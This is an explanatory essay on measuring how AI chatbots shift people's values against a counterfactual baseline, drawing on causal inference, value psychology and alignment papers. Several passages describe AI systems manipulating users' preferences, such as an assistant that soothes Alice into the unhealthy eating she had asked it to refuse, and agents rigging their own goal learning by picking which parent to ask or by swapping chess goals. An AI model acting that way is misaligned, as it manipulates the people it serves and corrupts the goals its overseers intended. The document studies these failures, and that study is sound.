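# Measuring how AI shifts people's values against what they would have come to value unassisted

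## Why an AI that helps find a person's values may change them

Researchers measure how an AI changes people's values by comparing what people value after using it with what they would have come to value without it. They can observe only the first, so they have to estimate the second. Before they can do that, they have to decide what "without it" means, since a person might otherwise have thought alone, talked to a friend or not considered the question. This problem arises both with ordinary chatbots and with proposals that a powerful AI should work out what people would want after reflection and then act on the answer.

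In an invented case, Ana sends most of what she can spare to her parents and younger brother. She asks a chatbot to help her think through how much she owes to strangers in distant countries compared with her family. The chatbot asks why closeness should matter, mentions how much further money goes in a poor country, brings up the promises she has made to her brother, and leaves the decision to her without recommending anything. Before the conversation, she thought that family comes first and that giving to strangers is kind but optional. Afterward, she thinks a stranger's hunger counts as much as a relative's, and she sets up a monthly donation.

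The transcript would not show whether the AI changed Ana's view. It records what she read and wrote before the change, and it could be the same if she was already most of the way there, or if she would have reached the same view alone with a notebook and a free evening. It could also be the same if the chatbot's opening topic made the difference, and she would still put her family first had it started with her brother instead of poverty abroad.

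An AI that makes no recommendation may still change a person's values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes someone who is offered a better-paid job in another city but whose partner would rather stay. A chatbot can set out considerations on both sides, leave the choice open, and still spend more of the exchange on the career than on the relationship. Any assistant that helps with such a question has to select which considerations to raise, how to frame them and how much attention to give each.

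### Acting on what people would want

The case for letting an AI look past a person's stated wishes starts with ordinary mistakes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagined a man named Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they were better informed and had reflected more. One fact is enough to work out Fred's, but working out Ana's might take facts about what her donation does, arguments she has never met, and a lot of time.

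Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligent AI should act on humankind's extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would act where those wishes agreed. He meant this as a starting point that the extrapolated people could replace with something better. He also noted in the essay that it was already obsolete, because two more days of thought had changed his mind about part of it.

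In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) discusses the idea as a form of indirect normativity, which means specifying an AI's goals by reference to what people would value under better conditions instead of writing the goals down. The motive is that the values people install in a sufficiently powerful AI would shape humanity's future, but people may not know what they truly want or what is in their interest. Bostrom pairs this with a principle of epistemic deference, which says that humans should defer to a superintelligence where they can because it is more likely than they are to hold true beliefs. That advice is harder to accept about what Ana would come to value than about the contents of a box, because telling her the prediction may help make it true.

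An AI cannot read a volition off a person's brain. It needs a procedure that takes in knowledge about Ana and returns a conclusion about what she would want. Yudkowsky called this procedure the "dynamic", but giving a procedure that name doesn't ensure that its conclusions are right. As he pointed out, one could give the same name to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. Programmers have to choose the first version, and he granted that several acceptable first versions might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard. He accepted this if the result was a good world to live in. It is a serious problem for anyone trying to measure influence, though, because part of the answer then comes from the procedure rather than the person.

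How much an AI shapes the values it helps a person find depends on what Yudkowsky called spread, the degree to which the person's extrapolated volition is unpredictable or random. If nearly every fair course of reflection would bring Ana to the same view about distant strangers, it matters little which argument the chatbot raises first. But if she would settle on one view after reading a philosopher and another after a week with her grandmother, an AI that reports one of these as her real view has in effect picked it for her. Yudkowsky expected wide spread on hard questions. For example, if Fred were a hunter-gatherer who had to specify an AI's code, he would need years of education first, and the different courses his life might take would produce different AIs. In Yudkowsky's design, an AI that found too much spread or self-contradiction would stop and call a programmer instead of guessing,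 a step that ordinary chatbot conversations lack.

Talking to a person is also different from predicting one. Yudkowsky's AI would run its extrapolation on a model of Fred and leave Fred alone until it acted. Yudkowsky still saw a loop, because the AI's output would be one of the major forces shaping the future it was trying to predict, and he had not yet worked out how to avoid an infinite regress. In Ana's conversation, the loop takes only minutes. If the chatbot's replies lean towards the view she seems to be approaching, they push her further towards it, and her next message then seems to confirm that she was heading there anyway.

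Ana can always object, but her objections protect her less well when the help itself changes what she would agree to. Yudkowsky's rule for human helpers has the same weakness. Under this rule, helpers should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, and if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept that.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Her developers have trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and in training it has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than reminding her of them, so it supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up content and endorses what happened, though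 she would have been horrified by it when she made the first request. The assistant changed her preferences without anyone intending it to. Carroll and colleagues ask which of her preferences should have authority. Her contentment at the end can't be used to decide this, because the assistant helped to produce it. Ana's satisfaction with her new view is weak evidence for the same reason.

### Values, attitudes and preferences

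Ana may have changed her values, her attitudes or her preferences, and studies of AI influence differ in which of these they measure. A value is a general priority that guides a person's choices across many situations. An attitude is a view on one issue, case or policy. A preference is a ranking of options or content, which researchers usually infer from choices. If Ana now agrees that people in rich countries should give away a tenth of their income, her attitude has changed. If she picks a malaria charity over a new phone for her brother, she shows a preference. Her values have changed only if she now gives more weight in general to the welfare of people she will never meet, including when she votes or looks for a job.

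A person's attitudes can change without her values changing. Ana may have learned that a donation does more good than she had thought, which would change her attitude to giving but not her values, just as Fred changes boxes but still wants the diamond. Or she may have come to understand an old value in a new way. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, describe research in which people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom thought of situations where a value such as equality was relevant. Some thought of treating all children equally, others of paying women and men the same salary, and others of abolishing racism. An AI could widen what Ana counts as a case of fairness without making fairness more important to her. A change in attitudes is therefore not enough to show a value shift, which is a change in a person's values between two times.

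Attitudes are the easiest to measure. Researchers ask people how far they agree with a statement. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, for example, more than 35,000 people filled in a values scale and rated their agreement that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Schwartz showed in *Basic Human Values* that people who put more weight on tradition and conformity tended to agree less. For preferences, researchers watch what people choose. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, participants repeatedly picked one of three ways to divide points between themselves and an unknown person. The designers of recommender systems, which select content for users, commonly rely on clicks, but these are a poor guide to values because they also depend on what was on offer.

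Measuring values takes a longer questionnaire, and much of the later evidence uses one built by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values by the goal behind each and arranges them in a circle, where neighbors such as power and achievement go together and values further apart, such as achievement and benevolence, tend to conflict. Two dimensions summarize the circle: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement (a person's own success and status) against self-transcendence (the welfare of others). In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) compare the circle to the continuum of colors, which can be divided as finely as one likes, and divide it into nineteen narrower values. The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR) measures each of the nineteen with three items. Each of the 57 items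 describes a person, such as someone who thinks it is important to care for nature, and respondents rate how much that person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Hanel and colleagues report that researchers have replicated the circular structure in over 80 countries, but *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* reports that studies of Chinese samples have given inconsistent results.

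The scores are relative. Someone who answers 5 to everything has the same priorities as someone who answers 3 to everything, so researchers subtract each person's average rating from their scores. If Ana rates concern for all people at 5 and her average is 4.2, her centered score for that value is 0.8. Since the centered scores sum to about zero, a rise in one lowers others, even if Ana cares about those values no less than before.

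Ana's case also shows how a sound instrument can miss a change. Rahman and colleagues mainly measure the difference between personal focus (openness to change and self-enhancement) and social focus (conservation and self-transcendence), which suits a choice between a career and a partner. But self-transcendence includes both benevolence, which is Schwartz's term for care for the people one is in frequent contact with, and universalism, his term for concern for the welfare of all people and of nature. If Ana came to care more about strangers and correspondingly less about her family, her score could stay the same.

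### What a comparison needs

Suppose the questionnaire does pick up a change in Ana. Comparing her answers before and after the conversation still mixes the AI's effect with the effects of everything else that happened that evening, including sitting down to think about the question at all. Isolating the AI's effect requires a counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person had one thing been different. Here, the counterfactual is how Ana would have answered after the same evening without the chatbot, and nobody can observe those answers.

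Researchers recruit many people and randomly assign some of them to use the AI. The rest form the control group. Because assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including how fast their members' values were already changing. Researchers can therefore use the control group to estimate how the AI users' values would have changed without the AI.

Suppose 200 people, 100 in each group, rate the importance of distant strangers' welfare from 1 to 6. Both groups start at an average of 3.8. The AI group ends at 4.3. The control group, who spent the same time thinking alone, ends at 3.9. A before-and-after comparison of the AI group alone would give an effect of 0.5 points, but subtracting the control group's rise of 0.1 gives an estimate of 0.4.

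Whether 0.4 is large depends on how much people differ from one another to begin with. The effect size d is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation of the measure, which is a gauge of how widely individual answers scatter around the average. If the standard deviation is 0.8,

d = (4.3 − 3.9) / 0.8 = 0.5.

If the answers follow a bell curve, the average AI user would then score higher than about 69 percent of the control group. Dividing by the standard deviation also lets researchers compare studies that use different scales.

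The AI could have produced the group's average difference of 0.4 points by moving everyone by 0.4, or by moving half of them by 0.8 and the rest not at all. If Ana had been among the 200 participants, she could not have learned from the experiment how much the AI moved her.

The measured effect also depends on what the control group did. Rahman and colleagues' control group read a fixed AI-written text about the same dilemma, so the comparison isolates the effect of conversing with the AI but doesn't show how reading the text affected people. The result might be different if the control group had thought alone or talked to friends, who also choose what to bring up. Each of these control conditions is a baseline, a course of value change against which one measures the AI's influence.

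Measuring how AI shifts people's values therefore raises two questions. The first is which baseline counts as un-steered. Data alone cannot answer this, because it depends partly on which influences on a person's values are legitimate. The second is whether anyone can observe the chosen baseline, either for a population or for an individual like Ana.

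## What it means for an AI to have shifted someone's values

Suppose Ana rates the importance of distant strangers' welfare at 3 out of 6 before she uses a chatbot and at 5 afterward. Her value shift is 2 points. How much of that shift the chatbot caused depends on what her second rating would have been without it.

Statisticians describe such comparisons with potential outcomes, which are the results a person would have under each of the conditions she might have faced. Let V(AI) stand for Ana's values at the end of the evening if she uses the chatbot, and V(b) for her values at the same moment under a baseline b, such as thinking alone for the same length of time. The induced shift is the difference:

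S(b) = V(AI) − V(b).

If Ana would have reached 4 by thinking alone, her induced shift relative to unassisted reflection is 5 − 4 = 1. If an evening with a friend who works for a charity would have brought her to 5, her induced shift relative to that evening is 0. Both figures are correct, so a claim about how far the chatbot moved her is incomplete without a baseline. When V is a profile of all nineteen values on Schwartz's questionnaire, S is a list of nineteen differences.

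Ana's rating rose by 2 points. It would have risen from 3 to 4 anyway, and the induced shift accounts for the rise from 4 to 5. The two changes can also cancel out. If the chatbot had reassured Ana that family comes first and left her at 3, her value shift would be 0 and her induced shift −1. Questionnaires before and after the conversation would show no change, even though the chatbot had prevented one.

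Researchers observe only one of the two terms, and for Ana the missing one is V(b). *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same notation for people who choose between pairs of AI responses. Each person has a preference within every pair they could have received, but their choice reveals only their preference within the pair they did receive. A control group gives only the average of V(b), so researchers can estimate the average induced shift but not Ana's.

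### Influence relative to inaction

Carroll and colleagues arrive at a similar definition from the theory of how AI systems choose actions. They argue that anyone who says an AI influenced a person has to specify a baseline for comparison, and they use an inaction policy as that baseline. A policy is a rule that determines the AI's next action in every situation. Under the inaction policy, the AI always does nothing.

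At each step the person is in a cognitive state, θ, which covers everything that affects how she evaluates what happens, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state comes with a reward function, a numerical scoring of outcomes that stands in for what the person wants. People change partly by chance, so the inaction policy leads to a probability distribution over sequences of states (θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on). Carroll and colleagues call this distribution the natural reward evolution. A policy π influences the person's reward function if it produces a different distribution:

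P(sequence of θ | π) ≠ P(sequence of θ | inaction).

Suppose that without AI, Ana has a 30 percent chance of coming to weigh strangers equally with her family within a year. A chatbot that raises the chance to 60 percent influences her. So does one that leaves the chance at 30 percent but brings the change forward from December to February, because the definition compares whole sequences. A chatbot that raises the chance to only 31 percent also influences her, because the definition doesn't measure how large the influence is.

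Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose such a measure. At each time t they take the distance between the person's expected preference state under the AI's policy and under a baseline policy π₀:

distance at t = d( E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀] ).

They add these distances up over time and would permit an AI only if the total and each step stay below set limits. For an educational AI, they suggest that the right baseline may be a human tutor rather than inaction. They leave the choice of baseline open, noting that it involves normative commitments.

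Carroll and colleagues separately define an incentive to influence, which is a property of the objective that developers train an AI to maximize. An objective creates this incentive if every policy that maximizes it changes the person's natural evolution. The definition includes side effects. In their example, an objective rewards an AI only for acting as randomly as possible. If random actions happen to change people, that objective creates an incentive to influence them, even though the AI gains nothing from the change. Earlier work had mostly reserved the term for cases where changing the person is itself a way to score higher. The broader definition suits measurement better because it doesn't require finding out what the AI or its developers were aiming at.

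These definitions are hard to apply to Ana for two reasons. First, θ includes beliefs, so a chatbot that merely told her how much a donation buys would count as having influenced her. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change in beliefs generally shouldn't count as a change in the reward function, but they point out that separating the two requires normative choices of its own. Second, inaction is hard to define. A chatbot that returned a blank reply to each of Ana's messages would be doing nothing in one sense, but without the chatbot she wouldn't have spent her evening getting blank replies. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction policy mainly as a theoretical tool, and recommend more caution about influence wherever inaction is hard to specify.

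### Choosing which parent to ask

An AI that asks people what to value may also be able to control their answers. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an AI that learns its goal from people while already acting on it. The AI can raise its score by pursuing its goal better or by causing itself to learn an easier one.

Their running example is a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever career that parent names. The child stands for the AI, and the parents stand for the people it consults. Banking is the easier goal and gives a reward of 10, compared with 1 for medicine. The child always follows the same procedure, and the only thing that varies is its prior, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to the parents' possible answers before it asks.

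Under one prior, the parents always agree, and they are equally likely to say banker or doctor. The child can learn which career both would name by asking either parent, so the choice of parent makes no difference. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process uninfluenceable. Formally, a fixed rule links each possible state of the world to a goal, and the child only finds out which state it is in.

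Under another prior, all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely. The process is then unriggable, because the chance of hearing "banker" is still one half whichever parent the child asks. But it is influenceable, because the parents would disagree half the time, and then the child's career depends on which one it asked.

No fixed rule that assigns goals to states of the world can reproduce how the child learns. Suppose the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. When the mother says banker, the child becomes certain of banking, although the father could still say either. The rule must therefore give banking with probability 1 when averaged over the two states that remain possible. This requires it to give banking in both, including the state where the father would say doctor. But by the same reasoning, when the father says doctor, the rule must give medicine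 in that same state, and it can't give both.

Under the last prior, the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, so it picks its career by choosing which parent to ask. This makes the process riggable. An AI in this position has a reason to ask the mother, even at a loss. If asking her loses 1 point under either goal, the child still scores 10 − 1 = 9 by asking her and 1 by asking the father. It therefore asks her, even though asking the father would score one point more whichever career is the goal.

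| The child's prior | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Chance that the choice of parent decides the career | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with equal chance | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | 1 | 0 | 1 | Riggable |

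A learning process is unriggable if, at every point, the expected goal is the same whatever policy the AI follows from there. The expected goal is the average of the possible final goals, weighted by their probabilities. A process can be unriggable for different reasons.

An uninfluenceable process has it because nobody can expect evidence to move their beliefs in a known direction. If the child gives a probability of one half to coming from a family of doctors, the answer will move that probability to 1 or to 0, and the average of the possible results is still one half. With μ for a state of the world and h for what the AI does and observes,

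Σ P(h | π) × P(μ | h) = P(μ),

where the sum runs over all possible h. The policy π appears on the left but has dropped out on the right. Since the goal depends only on μ, the expected goal doesn't depend on π either. When all four combinations are equally likely, the independence has a different source. The mother and the father simply have the same odds of saying banker, and this protects no individual child from having its career settled by the choice of parent.

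Armstrong and colleagues proved that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected goals, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough. The goals match on average but can differ in individual cases, sometimes strangely. When the four combinations of parents' answers are equally likely, the counterpart gives a child whose parents both say banker the goal "3/2 banker minus 1/2 doctor", which neither parent proposed, and gives a child whose parents disagree an even mixture of the two careers.

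### Asking what the answer would have been

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. In their example, an AI is told to maximize whatever goal is written in an envelope an hour from now. The AI can write the goal itself, so the process is highly riggable. If the AI is instead told to maximize the goal that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the AI on, it can still write its own message, but this no longer affects its goal.

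The general method starts from a default policy for the AI. In each possible state of the world, the correct goal is the one the original process would have produced if the AI had followed that default, whatever the AI actually does. If the child's default is to ask its mother, the correct career is the one she would name. The child may still ask its father, but his answer matters only as evidence of what she would have said.

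One test of this used a small grid world, where the AI could walk to either parent, a pile of money or a stethoscope, and lost 0.1 points per move. The father stood closer than the mother. An ordinary agent adopted the answer of the first parent it asked, while a counterfactual agent acted on what the mother would say.

When both parents were certain to say doctor, the ordinary agent learned never to ask. Without an answer, it counted as half banker and half doctor, so it went for the money and scored 4.9 by its own measure. It scored −0.1 by the goal that either parent would have given it, while the counterfactual agent fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9. When all four combinations of answers were equally likely, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer. Its expected score was 5.2 by its own measure but only 2.45 by the mother's standard, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual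 agent. Over many such runs, each agent would have become a banker half the time and a doctor half the time, so counting careers would not have distinguished them.

The mother's answer was correct in these experiments because the researchers had made asking her the default. If they had made asking the father the default, the same ordinary agent would have been right every time. The default policy plays the same role as the baseline b in Ana's induced shift. An AI built on this method would act on an estimate of V(b), what Ana would have come to value without the AI, so somebody would still have to choose b and find a way to make that estimate. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance. That is hard to reconcile with letting people correct an AI that has misunderstood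 them.

### When the AI reverses everyone

A process can be unriggable and still let an AI turn every outcome into its opposite. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides which side an AI will play in a game of chess. If the coin lands heads, the AI plays white and its goal is for white to win, and if it lands tails, the AI plays black and its goal is for black to win. Before the toss, the AI can swap the goals but not the sides, so that its goal would be for its opponent to win. Since losing on purpose is much easier than winning, it makes the swap. The chance that its goal is a win for white is one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable, even though the AI has reversed the goal that each result of the toss would have given it.

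An AI could shift the values of everyone in a study without changing the overall distribution of views. Suppose 100 people each think about what they owe to strangers. Unassisted, 50 would settle on a rating of 5 and 50 on a rating of 2. With the AI, everyone who would have reached 5 reaches 2, and vice versa. The average is 3.5 either way, so the effect size d is 0. The spread and every other summary of how many people hold which view are also unchanged. Yet the induced shift is 3 points for every person, upward for half of them and downward for the rest.

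Applied to the group as a whole, Kanwal and Tran's measure would give a distance of zero, because it compares expected states. Carroll and colleagues' definition is more sensitive. It compares entire distributions, so it would detect an AI that drove people to the extremes, or drew them all to the middle, without moving the average. But under this definition, too, the AI would have no influence on the group of 100 or on the chess player's goal before the toss, because the distributions are identical. To detect the reversal, one would have to apply the definition to each person separately, using that person's own V(b) for comparison.

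Researchers can recover part of what is lost in the averages if something they know beforehand predicts where people were heading. In the chess example, sorting the games by the coin toss is enough. Among games that came up heads, the AI aims for white to win if it left the goals alone and for black to win if it swapped them. In the study of 100 people, a first questionnaire might show who leans towards 5. If those people end near 5 in the control group and near 2 in the AI group, researchers can see the reversal. They will not see it if nothing they can measure beforehand predicts people's direction, and even good predictors leave the effect on any single person uncertain.

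A complete reversal is unlikely outside a thought experiment, but partial cancellation has already come up in practice. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 participants rate how immoral various acts were on a scale of 1 to 9. They instructed a chatbot to argue for leniency if a participant's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Among participants who had ratings on both sides, the low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average and the high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Weighting both kinds equally, the average rating rose by about 0.4 points, half of the 0.8 by which ratings moved in the chatbot's direction. Teng and colleagues avoided this cancellation by counting each change as positive if it followed the chatbot's direction and negative if it went against it. They could do so because they had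 set the direction themselves, but nobody has a record of which way an ordinary chatbot pushed each user.

### Four claims that need different evidence

Someone who says that an AI changed a person's values may mean that the values changed, that the AI caused the change, that the direction of the change depended on the AI, or that the change was bad. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

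To show that values changed, researchers need at least two measurements of values, far enough apart in time for the claim they want to make. The shift in value priorities in *Deflecting the Value Compass* was strongest right after the conversation and had receded by the next task, so it supports a claim about what people gave weight to at that moment but is weak evidence about their lasting priorities. Researchers also need to measure values rather than attitudes. Teng and colleagues collected ratings of attitudes, in the sense used here, although their title refers to "moral values". Each rating concerns a particular case, such as a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor performance.

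A causal claim needs V(b), or an average of it from a control group under a named baseline. It doesn't require a change in values, as Ana's case shows if the chatbot keeps her at 3. Conversation records can't provide V(b), however many there are. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot, for signs that users were handing over their moral judgments, among other risks. They describe most of what they measured as a potential for distortion, because transcripts seldom reveal a user's values. In some conversations, users regretted sending messages that the chatbot had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". These remarks are better evidence than the drafts alone, but they are still the users' own estimates of what they would have done otherwise.

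Suppose a randomized experiment shows that a chatbot raised people's concern for strangers relative to thinking alone. The chatbot might have done this only by keeping them thinking about the question for longer, in which case a chatbot with different arguments might have had the same effect. Steering is an induced shift whose direction depends on what the AI does or selects. To show steering, researchers have to vary the AI. They could randomly assign people to chatbots that raise different considerations, or the same ones in a different order, and compare the values people end up with. This applies the test for riggability to people's values. As with the parents, a difference between the group averages would show that the shift depends on the AI, but equal averages wouldn't rule that out.

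Teng and colleagues' results point towards steering, since ratings moved up or down with the chatbot's instructions, while ratings of acts that participants discussed with a neutral chatbot stayed at 5.4. However, the starting rating determined the direction of those instructions. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people rate the same thing again, which would produce the same pattern without any persuasion. The comparison ratings began near the middle, where such drift would hardly show. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation. Randomly assigning people with the same starting rating to a lenient or a strict chatbot would exclude it directly.

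Showing that a change was bad requires a standard of better and worse as well as a baseline. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) formalizes a common account of harm, in which a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. This account has the same structure as the induced shift, but it compares well-being instead of values. It leaves open which idea of well-being to use for Ana. A monthly donation that leaves less for her brother may be a loss by the priorities she had before the conversation, but it is a gain by her new ones.

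Sharma and colleagues propose a standard that doesn't depend on whether the person is better off. In their framework, a change in behavior is disempowering only if the person's picture of reality grows less accurate, her value judgments are no longer authentic to her own values, or her actions stop matching those values. In one of their examples, someone understands that a forest matters ecologically, but a conversation with an AI pressures her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above it. Applying this standard to Ana would require knowing which values are authentically hers, and we can't determine that from her questionnaire scores.

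An AI that shifts someone's values only slightly may still have done badly. Kanwal and Tran note that no intervention is a poor baseline where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, because leaving those preferences alone preserves the damage. Carroll and colleagues make a related point with two stories. In one, an AI turns a man into a conspiracy theorist who then welcomes more of the same. In the other, an AI trainer nudges a tired woman to exercise until she is glad of the nudges. Their mathematical models of the two cases are identical, including the rewards and the effects of each action. Many people would object to the first and approve of the second, and we could not explain why by measuring how far each person's values shifted.

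## How values move when people reflect without an AI

People's answers change from week to week, and their values develop over decades. Answers can also change when people only think, or when someone asks them the same question again. Comparing Ana's answers before and after she uses the chatbot may therefore not isolate its influence. If her values would have stayed the same without the chatbot, her first questionnaire would supply V(b), the missing term in her induced shift, and the comparison would work.

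### The same questions a week later

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people judge six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated each act from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not do it). Six to eight days later they rated the same acts again, with only the characters' names changed.

Psychologists usually summarize stability with the retest correlation, r. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if the first answers don't help predict the second. Here r averaged 0.66. On a typical dilemma, 49 percent of participants changed their rating, by almost two points on average, and 14 percent crossed from one side of the scale to the other. Only about one participant in twenty repeated their ratings on all six dilemmas.

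Few of these changes seem to come from careful reflection. When 241 of the participants came back for a third round, those who had changed a rating once were more likely to change it again, whereas a change made for good reasons should tend to last. Only 16 percent said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and these people made about 17 percent of the rating changes between the first two rounds. The other changes may reflect careless answering, or people's moral judgments may really waver that much. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong could not tell which. Either way, a before-and-after comparison would attribute these changes to the AI.

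People change their answers most on questions they find closely balanced. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people, six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled. Participants made their own usual choice at least 99 percent of the time on the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88 percent of the time on the three that divided people. Someone who tossed a coin all 20 times would match their own usual choice about 59 percent of the time on average. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

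Boerstler and colleagues estimated from each participant's choices how much weight they gave to features such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list. Participants' choices were less stable when their own weights rated the two patients more closely. Some participants may have been indifferent between the two patients, so their choices could vary without any change in their priorities. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a moral question is probably torn about it too, so researchers should expect answers to those questions to shift a lot.

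In the same study, Boerstler and colleagues separated participants' inconsistency from the limits of the method. They fitted a model to each session's choices and checked how often two models of the same person would pick the same patient. These models agreed about 80 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for models of two different people. Models fitted to a simulated participant who always followed the same rules agreed only 89 percent of the time, because each session provided limited data. The real participants therefore appeared about nine percentage points less consistent than a perfectly consistent person would have.

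### The same values years later

Values, being general priorities, might be steadier than verdicts on single cases. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed 3,962 adults for three years and described their value priorities as highly stable. However, retest correlations for values are often no higher than those for the dilemmas. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) gave Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire to 270 people in their twenties three times over eight years. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) measured nine of Schwartz's ten values in 1,599 Dutch people seven times over twelve years. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024)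 asked 2,875 Australians to pick the most and least important value from each of several short lists, then repeated the survey two years later.

| Study | What people judged | Time between measurements | Average retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | Six moral dilemmas | 6–8 days | 0.66 |
| Lake and colleagues | Twenty values | 2 years | 0.55 |
| Vecchione and colleagues | Ten values | 4 years | 0.69, then 0.77 |
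| Leijen and colleagues | Nine values | 1–3 years | 0.53 |
| Leijen and colleagues | Nine values | 12 years | 0.44 |

In the Dutch data, the correlation between two measurements was about 0.54 when they were one year apart and 0.53 when they were three years apart. If people's values had been drifting steadily, the three-year correlation would have been clearly lower. Most of the shortfall from 1 must therefore come from something already present after a year, such as imprecise questions or passing moods. If all of the one-year shortfall is noise of this kind, the twelve-year correlation of the underlying values is roughly 0.44 / 0.54, or 0.8.

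How stable a value is also depends on how much it matters to the person. For the value of having wealth and resources, Lake and colleagues estimated a stability correlation of 0.25 around the 20th percentile of importance and 0.92 around the 80th. For concern for all people, the value most relevant to Ana's question, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The two benevolence values, which cover care for people close to oneself, did not follow this pattern. A control group that cares less about a value than the AI users do may therefore be a poor guide to how the AI users would have changed without AI.

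Some long-term changes in values follow a consistent direction. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used two German surveys that tracked people for 18 and 26 years. They found that people's values kept changing up to about age 40, and that self-transcendence and conservation rose with age while self-enhancement fell. Vecchione and colleagues found the same two increases among people in their twenties, and Leijen and colleagues found the most change in the youngest generation they studied. A study that followed chatbot users from age 25 to 30 would therefore probably find them becoming more concerned with other people's welfare, even if the chatbot had not affected their values.

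### What thinking alone does

Ana's evening is too short for aging to matter, but thinking can shift attitudes within a single session. In experiments by the psychologist Abraham Tesser and his colleagues, participants had a partner who came across as likeable or dislikeable. Some then had time to think about the partner, while others did a distracting task. Compared with the distracted participants, those who thought about a likeable partner ended up with a more favorable view, and those who thought about a dislikeable partner with a less favorable one, even though they had learned nothing new in the meantime. Tesser's explanation, as Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) describe it, is that thinking leads people to make their evaluations more consistent.

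Thinking about something can make a person's existing attitude toward it more extreme, which psychologists call the mere thought effect. Tormala, Leone and Clarkson refer to repeated demonstrations of it in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect* (2011). The usual explanation is that people with more time come up with more thoughts that agree with the attitude they already have. Some experiments found a stronger effect in people who enjoy thinking, while others found a stronger effect in people who don't. *Need for cognition and thought-induced attitude polarization* (1998) presents evidence that the second result may have arisen because participants guessed what the experimenters expected.

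If the effect carries over to moral questions, an evening of thinking alone would tend to push Ana further in whichever direction she already leaned. If she leaned slightly towards helping strangers, she might have set up her donation without the chatbot. A researcher who assumed that she would not otherwise have changed would attribute the whole change to the chatbot.

The kind of thinking may matter as well as the amount. In a 1991 experiment, Wilson and Schooler had people evaluate jams, some of them after analyzing the reasons for their preferences. JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making* reports that the control participants' preferences were close to experts' ratings, while those of people who had analyzed their reasons matched the ratings much less well. The suggested explanation is that introspection drew attention to noticeable but irrelevant features. Something similar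 could happen to Ana if she finds it easier to state how far money goes in a poor country than why her brother matters to her. But the jam experiment concerned preferences, and it had expert ratings as a standard of quality, whereas there is no agreed list of correct values against which to score Ana.

Other exercises in thinking may have no effect. Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that asking people to explain how a complex policy works makes their political views less extreme. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three preregistered attempts to replicate this, with 306, 405 and 343 participants, and none of the key effects was statistically significant. Researchers therefore have to measure what unassisted reflection does for the question and instructions they are using, because they can't infer it from a general rule that thinking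 polarizes or moderates people.

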